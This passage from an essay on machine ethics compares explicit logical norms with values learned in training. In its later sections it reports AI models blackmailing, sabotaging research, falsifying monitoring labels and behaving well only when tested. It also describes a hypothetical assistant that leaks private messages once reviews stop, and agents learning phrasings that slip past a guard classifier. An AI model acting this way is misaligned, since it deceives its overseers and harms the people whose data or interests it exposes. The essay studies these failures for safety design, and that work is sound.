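Many moral decisions are choices between several good things, none of which is a duty. Sileno and Zurek use values for these choices, and their system maximises those values within the limits that norms set. When there are several values, a function combines them into one score.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant for a test result that shows a serious illness, and her doctor can speak to her tomorrow. The assistant scores four replies from 0 to 10 on how well they inform her and how calm they leave her. Two norms apply: only a doctor may tell a patient a diagnosis, and nobody may deceive a patient.

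| Reply | Informed | Calm | Total | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result now | 10 | 3 | 13 | Only doctors give diagnoses |
| Say it has arrived and book a call for tomorrow | 6 | 6 | 12 | None |
| Ask her to phone again next week | 2 | 5 | 7 | None |
| Say it has not arrived | 0 | 10 | 10 | No deception |

The assistant would give her the result if it had no norms, but under the norms two replies are acceptable, and it books the call. Following the norms lowers the score by one point, which may be worth it if the scores are unreliable.

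Now suppose a new law requires the clinic to give patients their results on the day they ask. Every reply then breaks at least one norm, so the acceptable region is empty. Sileno and Zurek's model has a further function that suspends enough norms in the particular situation to make some action acceptable, using values to choose which ones. Suspending the rule about doctors permits a reply worth 13, compared with 12 for suspending the new law, so the assistant gives the result.

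The outcome depends on how the values are combined. If calm counts double, the four totals become 16, 18, 12 and 20. Booking the call now then scores higher than giving the result, which favours overriding the new law, but the lie scores highest. A function that only maximized total value would suspend both the law and the ban on deception, and the assistant would tell her that no result had arrived. Sileno and Zurek do not commit to a procedure, but they mention the option of overriding a norm only when the gain exceeds a threshold. A designer would probably also want a list of norms that the function may never suspend.

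The clinic could instead state the whole trade-off as norms. Sileno and Zurek show two ways to do this, and call the translation lossy. The clinic could oblige the assistant to choose the best reply in each situation, which here means a norm that it must book a call. Or it could forbid any reply that scores below some minimum. With equal weights and a minimum of 11, giving the result and booking the call both pass, so the norm doesn't distinguish between them.

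The norm about booking a call also records the answer without the considerations behind it. If the clinic learned that patients spend the night terrified after such a message, an assistant working from values would change its choice once the scores changed, while one working from the norm would keep booking calls until somebody rewrote it. Lawmakers accept this drawback all the time. A speed limit reduces the trade-off between safety and travel time to a single number, which drivers can follow and the police can check. Trade-offs can therefore be written as norms, but only after somebody has made them, and this works best when circumstances do not vary much.

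### Can a system that follows its duties be dangerous?

The objections so far concern norms that fail to express what people want, but D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI system could follow a respectable moral theory and still endanger humanity. He considers deontology, the family of theories on which duties do not depend mainly on consequences. Deontology seems safe because many of its duties forbid harm.

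Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. This explains why you may not kill one person to save another. D'Alessandro shows how the principle can lead to a conclusion that few people would accept:

1. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a harm, and causing the pleasure is a benefit.
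3. A harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a new person's life to that person are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is impermissible to have children.

A system that accepted this might just refuse to help with fertility treatment. But on some versions of deontology, an agent must also prevent its own future wrongs. If the system expected people to use it to settle other galaxies, it would expect to help create perhaps 10²³ people. To avoid that, it might disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now. A system that could not use force might still persuade people to stop having children.

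Other forms of deontology have similar problems. Contractualists may object that nobody can consent to being born. Some philosophers deny that the number of victims matters, and one of their proposals is to choose whom to save by a lottery weighted by numbers. If the choice were between losing half of humanity and losing all of it, such a lottery would result in extinction one time in three.

An obvious remedy is to add an absolute rule against endangering people. D'Alessandro replies that a strict version would leave the system unable to act, because almost every action carries some risk of serious harm. A self-driving car, for example, would never leave its garage. A version that allows risks below a threshold gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, so the system would have no basis for preferring a thousand deaths to extinction.

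Logics that rank violations already solve part of this problem. For example, the answer-set supervisor for Pac-Man compares violations by level and weight, so its designer could rank extinction as the worst outcome. But D'Alessandro is right that any threshold for acceptable risk will be somewhat arbitrary.

Another answer is to weaken the principle about harm. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, it would be permissible to create a life with 30 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. D'Alessandro objects that the closer the weights of harms and benefits get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. This objection matters much less to an engineer who wants a safe system than to a philosopher defending deontology.

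D'Alessandro's argument also concerns powerful systems that can morally evaluate almost anything they might do, and he accepts that deontology may be useful in more limited ones. The clinic's norm base contains no general principle about harm that could imply a ban on having children. It also contains no norm permitting the clinic's assistant to disable people, so a restrictive default would rule this out. The argument has more force against proposals like those of Kim and colleagues and of Olson, which derive duties from a few general principles.

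D'Alessandro suspects that most people would start to doubt their ethical theory if they found that it favoured extinction, and he thinks we can't rely on an AI system to do the same. Explicit norms have a further advantage here, because people can test a theory written as formulas with a theorem prover, as in LogiKEy, and reject it before any system acts on it, provided that somebody thinks of the right question. In a reply to online comments, D'Alessandro adds that a deontological agent's behaviour depends on how it interprets its rules as well as on their wording.

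### All of ethics, a core, or an approximation

These objections bear differently on three claims that people might make for explicit norms.

The most ambitious claim is that norms can capture all of ethics. This would require a finite list of exceptions, definitions of moral terms such as "cruel" that a system could apply, and somebody to settle every trade-off beforehand. McDowell's and Dancy's arguments do not prove this impossible, but nobody has written such a code, and a designer should not plan on having one.

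A more modest claim is that norms can capture a core of prohibitions. General prohibitions are the hardest to defend because of extreme cases. Many people doubt even a ban on killing the innocent if one death would save a million lives. Prohibitions that seem to have no exceptions often exclude the difficult cases in their wording, as "do not torture babies just for fun" does. Narrow prohibitions for a particular role, such as a ban on sending a patient's file to an advertiser, are more promising. Such a core is worth having, though it protects people only from wrongs that somebody has thought to list.

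The claim that norms usefully approximate good judgement withstands these objections best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why an action is right from principles that help people decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A particularist could consistently reject every explanatory principle and still use a code as a guide.

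Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular code is a good guide. Much of the research comparing rules with expert judgement in other fields suggests that rules do better. But researchers can check a prediction about whether a patient will recover by waiting to see what happens. To check ethical verdicts, they have to compare the code with people's considered judgements, which differ and may be mistaken. A code that agreed with those judgements nine times out of ten could still be a poor choice if its errors were serious or another method did better on the same cases.

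## Explicit norms compared with values learned in training

The main alternative to a formal code, already used by leading AI developers, is to describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, then train it until its behaviour fits the description. The model itself, rather than a formal reasoner, has to work out what the description requires in each case.

### Written values and how developers use them

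OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

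OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority and that the higher level prevails in a conflict. In defeasible deontic logic, this ranking would be a superiority relation. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and neither users nor developers can override them, so a user can't get help with making a bomb by insisting. Defaults are weaker, so a user's request that the model make fun of him overrides the default against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts of the Spec and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

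OpenAI's guidance stops resembling logic when the ranking doesn't settle a case. For actions with side effects, OpenAI lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible steps, keeping the action in proportion to its purpose and avoiding bad surprises. It expects the model to balance these against finishing the task quickly, and it illustrates the intended balance with short examples of good and bad replies but gives no formula.

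OpenAI also says that it gives its models more than an instruction to be helpful and safe because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs are right, and because a rule that short would leave people with nothing specific to debate. Giving people specific norms to debate was one of the original reasons for writing norms in logic, but norms written in ordinary English can do this too.

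Anthropic's equivalent is a 20,000-word constitution that describes the values, character and ethical framework of its model, Claude (discussed in Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Anthropic uses it both when it trains Claude on examples and in reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution is therefore closer than OpenAI's rules to McDowell's picture of a good person, who knows more than any set of rules expresses.

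Publishing such a document does not make a model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The company had given four reasons for this in March. Training may lag behind revisions of the text, it may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

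### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how well training prepares a model for situations unlike those it trained on. Their tests were fictional scenarios in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers trained versions of it on different data and repeated the tests:

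| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An assistant resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists them and discusses the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| It advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test had surprisingly little effect unless the examples included reasons. Training on examples of the assistant advising a user who faced a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of near copies of the test, with about 1/28 as much data, even though the assistant did not face the dilemma itself.

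The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training on it, the researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The researchers' impression is that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour work best together.

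Separate audits covered a wider range of misbehaviour than the test. Training on near copies of the test improved the test score but not the audit results, so a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the problem was solved. Training on the advice improved both. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

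In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report similar success with known problems. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

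Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. They also stress that a perfect score on their tests would not guarantee safety.

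### The argument from scored behaviour

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that no amount of better training data could provide such a guarantee. Baum and Jahn also helped to develop GRACE. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Reinforcement learning changes a model only through the scores that its behaviour receives. A prohibition therefore reaches the model as a price: doing the forbidden thing costs something if somebody notices.
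2. An episode counts as scored if the model's behaviour in it has consequences, such as an adjustment in training, a test result or a decision about deployment. Every training episode is scored by definition.
3. Suppose that one policy, πu, always complies, and another, πc, complies only when it estimates that the episode is probably scored. In the paper's example, an email assistant forwards no private messages while somebody reviews its traffic. Once the reviews stop, it forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation.
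4. If both policies behave identically in all scored episodes, any training objective L that depends only on those episodes gives L(πu) = L(πc). Training then has no basis for preferring either policy.
5. Systems in use will act in unscored episodes, because scoring everything is too expensive.
6. Models can tell scored episodes from unscored ones better than chance.
7. Good behaviour in training and tests therefore can't establish that a system will comply when nobody is scoring it.

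Steps 5 and 6 are assumptions about the world, and the other steps are nearly true by definition. Disguising tests as real use does not help, because a disguised test is still scored, and the model may also learn to recognise anything that distinguishes it from real use. The problem differs from an ordinary shortage of data. Developers could collect more examples of a rare disease, but any unscored episode they used for training would become a scored one.

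Baum and colleagues also argue that repeated training selects for models whose failures escape detection. Developers release a model, find failures, train against them and start again, which removes the failures they find and keeps the ones they miss. Agents make the problem worse because they choose their own tools and channels, and can therefore influence whether anyone observes them. Baum and colleagues cite studies in which trained models behaved differently depending on whether they seemed to be under observation, though the effect varied widely between models.

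The proposed remedy is a symbolic layer outside the policy that would block forbidden actions whether or not the agent believed it was being watched. Baum and colleagues compare this to the way societies regulate companies. Regulators require a compliance department that is independent of the profit motive, and in some areas they forbid a company to operate without a licence, rather than trying to give it a conscience.

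### Objections and replies

Step 4 is correct, but it applies to every difference between policies that never appears in a scored episode. For example, it applies to a policy that complies except on leap days after 2040, which nobody worries about because training is very unlikely to produce it. How much to worry about πc likewise depends on how likely training is to produce it.

Baum and colleagues take no position on which policy training favours. A tendency towards simple policies would favour πu, which never has to estimate whether it is being scored. A tendency to reuse existing abilities could favour πc, since models can already recognise many tests. They conclude only that behaviour can't certify unconditional compliance. This is compatible with the view of evhub (2025), an Anthropic researcher, who in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thinks most current language models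 are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

The claim about selection depends even more on likelihood. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 900 always comply, 90 break a norm openly, and 10 break it only when nobody is scoring them. Developers catch the 90 and retrain them. If all 90 learn to comply, 1% of the models will break the norm when unscored, but if all 90 learn to hide their violations, 10% will. The argument doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth. The experiments on Claude suggest the answer depends on the training data, since training on near copies of the test improved only the test score, while training on advice also improved the audit results. But the audits were scored too, so even the better result doesn't directly show how models behave when unscored.

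Evidence from inside the model might help, because the proof covers only objectives based on behaviour. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes work at Anthropic on a version of Claude that seemed perfectly aligned in tests but had recognised that they were tests. Baum and colleagues have three replies:

- If researchers check a detector against labels based on observed behaviour, the detector inherits the original problem.
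- If they train the model against the detector, they select for models that pass it.
- They can check the detector on models they have deliberately made deceptive, but it may not work on deception that arose by itself.

These replies are reasons to doubt any guarantee that a detector will catch every hidden violation, but one that caught half of them would still be valuable. Lindsey argues that such tools are becoming more urgent because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, though its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

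Another answer is to let the model read the norms while it works. The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes a rule against one form of conditional behaviour: the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test. Baum and colleagues reply that training scores also teach a model how to act on a text it reads. The model may have learned to follow the rule only where doing so raises its score, which looks the same in training as accepting the rule's authority.

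The symbolic layer has a problem too, because it usually relies on learned components to recognise what the agent is doing. Baum and colleagues accept that a guard consisting entirely of a language model would be open to their own argument. They therefore want a symbolic core, with learned components used only to interpret the situation and match actions to types. Trainers would reward these components for correct labels, not for completing the agent's task, so the components would gain nothing by behaving differently when unobserved. Their errors should then be ordinary mistakes, though Baum and colleagues admit that the agent could look for the components' blind spots.

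That admission matters a lot if the agent keeps learning. If a classifier recognises 96% of messages that disclose private data, and the agent's messages vary at random, 4% of the disclosures get through. But an agent that gains from disclosure will learn which phrasings get through, and may come to use little else. This is the same kind of selection that Baum and colleagues describe for training. The layer is much safer when it relies on facts that the agent can't influence, such as the clinic's list of emergency services.

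Finally, the remedy works only for prohibitions that people can list, and blocking actions does little to enforce duties to act. Baum and colleagues leave some forms of manipulation and misleading framing to human oversight and, where necessary, to something like a trained disposition. They object only to treating these open-textured norms as the standard for all other norms.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) looks for ways to control an advanced system's motivations well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even where that behaviour could succeed. Baum and colleagues think this is the wrong goal for prohibitions that people can list, even if somebody could verify the motivations, because an unsupervised system would then have final authority over its own conduct. This is a good reason to block whatever harmful actions people can specify, but a very capable system still needs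 good motivations because it may find harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

### Comparing the two routes

**Transparency.** People can read the norms in either approach, and most would find the Model Spec easier to read than a page of formulas. But a reasoner can show how a decision follows from particular norms and facts, while a trained model's explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. Jahn and colleagues argue that derivations help people to understand and contest decisions. This is plausible, but they present no study in which patients or other users tried to do so. Any part of the decision left to a language model stays opaque.

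Deleting a norm from a norm base has much more predictable effects than removing a behaviour from a trained model, because a reasoner can recompute every verdict that depended on the norm. In experiments with Pac-Man, deleting a rule could change an agent's behaviour without retraining, although some new rules left the agent stuck until it trained again. Developers can edit a model's written specification in an afternoon, but the model may not follow the new text until they retrain it. Even then, removing a behaviour can be hard. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering examples of an unwanted trait out of the training data often works badly. The traits studied in Google's Gemini included confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example replies removed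 these traits, but dropping the same prompts did not.

Logic has its clearest measured advantage over training in verification. When Hong and colleagues added checks in code to three agents, violations of the requirements the code covered fell from at least 20% of tasks to zero. No amount of testing can give the same assurance about a trained policy. OpenAI tests its models with a small number of examples that cover as many of the statements in its Model Spec as possible, which helps find failures but can't rule them out. Logic loses this advantage if the check receives false information.

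Training probably handles unforeseen cases better than explicit norms do. Kutasov and colleagues measured improvements in situations quite unlike the training data, whereas a norm base with no relevant norm can only fall back on its default. A general norm can still cover a new case if the system recognises that its terms apply. Measuring the difference would require testing both methods on the same unfamiliar ethical cases. The experiments on PL-Guard and on translated rulebooks mainly compared logic with a rulebook in the prompt, so they don't show how large the difference is.

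Writing norms in logic takes expert work in each new field, as it did for the GDPR. One round of training can improve behaviour in many fields at once, and the data set can be small, such as 3 million tokens of advice. But Anthropic ran many experiments to find data that worked. A clinic that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a check to outgoing messages. Baum and colleagues expect containment to reduce performance and warn that companies under competitive pressure will cut containment first, so they address their proposal to governments. Simple checks don't necessarily reduce performance. The agents that Hong and colleagues tested did no worse with them.

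### Using both

The two routes suit different norms, and a system can use both. Code could enforce prohibitions whose conditions it can check exactly, while training prepares the model for the rest. Only some of OpenAI's hard rules would be suitable for enforcement in code. Most of them are prohibitions, but a program can't easily recognise whether a reply contributes to a catastrophe or breaks a law.

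Logic could also be useful before training. A formaliser could translate a specification's levels of authority and most important rules into logic, and a model finder could then search for situations in which two hard rules conflict. The developers would have to resolve such a conflict anyway, and it is better to find it in the text than in a trained model's behaviour. The finished system would need no symbolic layer, though somebody would still have to check the translation.

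Derivations might also be used as training material, though this is more speculative. Claude learned more from examples that discussed ethical reasons than from examples of good behaviour alone, and a reasoner can supply the norms and facts behind each verdict. Kutasov and colleagues did not test training on derivations. A derivation that shows only that one norm outranks another may not help, since it gives no reason to accept the ranking.

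Developers who combine the routes should be careful about training a model on the guard's verdicts. If every blocked message lowers the model's score, the model may learn to avoid disclosing private data, or it may learn to phrase disclosures so that the guard misses them. The clinic could still show the assistant why the guard blocked a message, but keep some of the guard's checks out of later training so that they remain an independent test.
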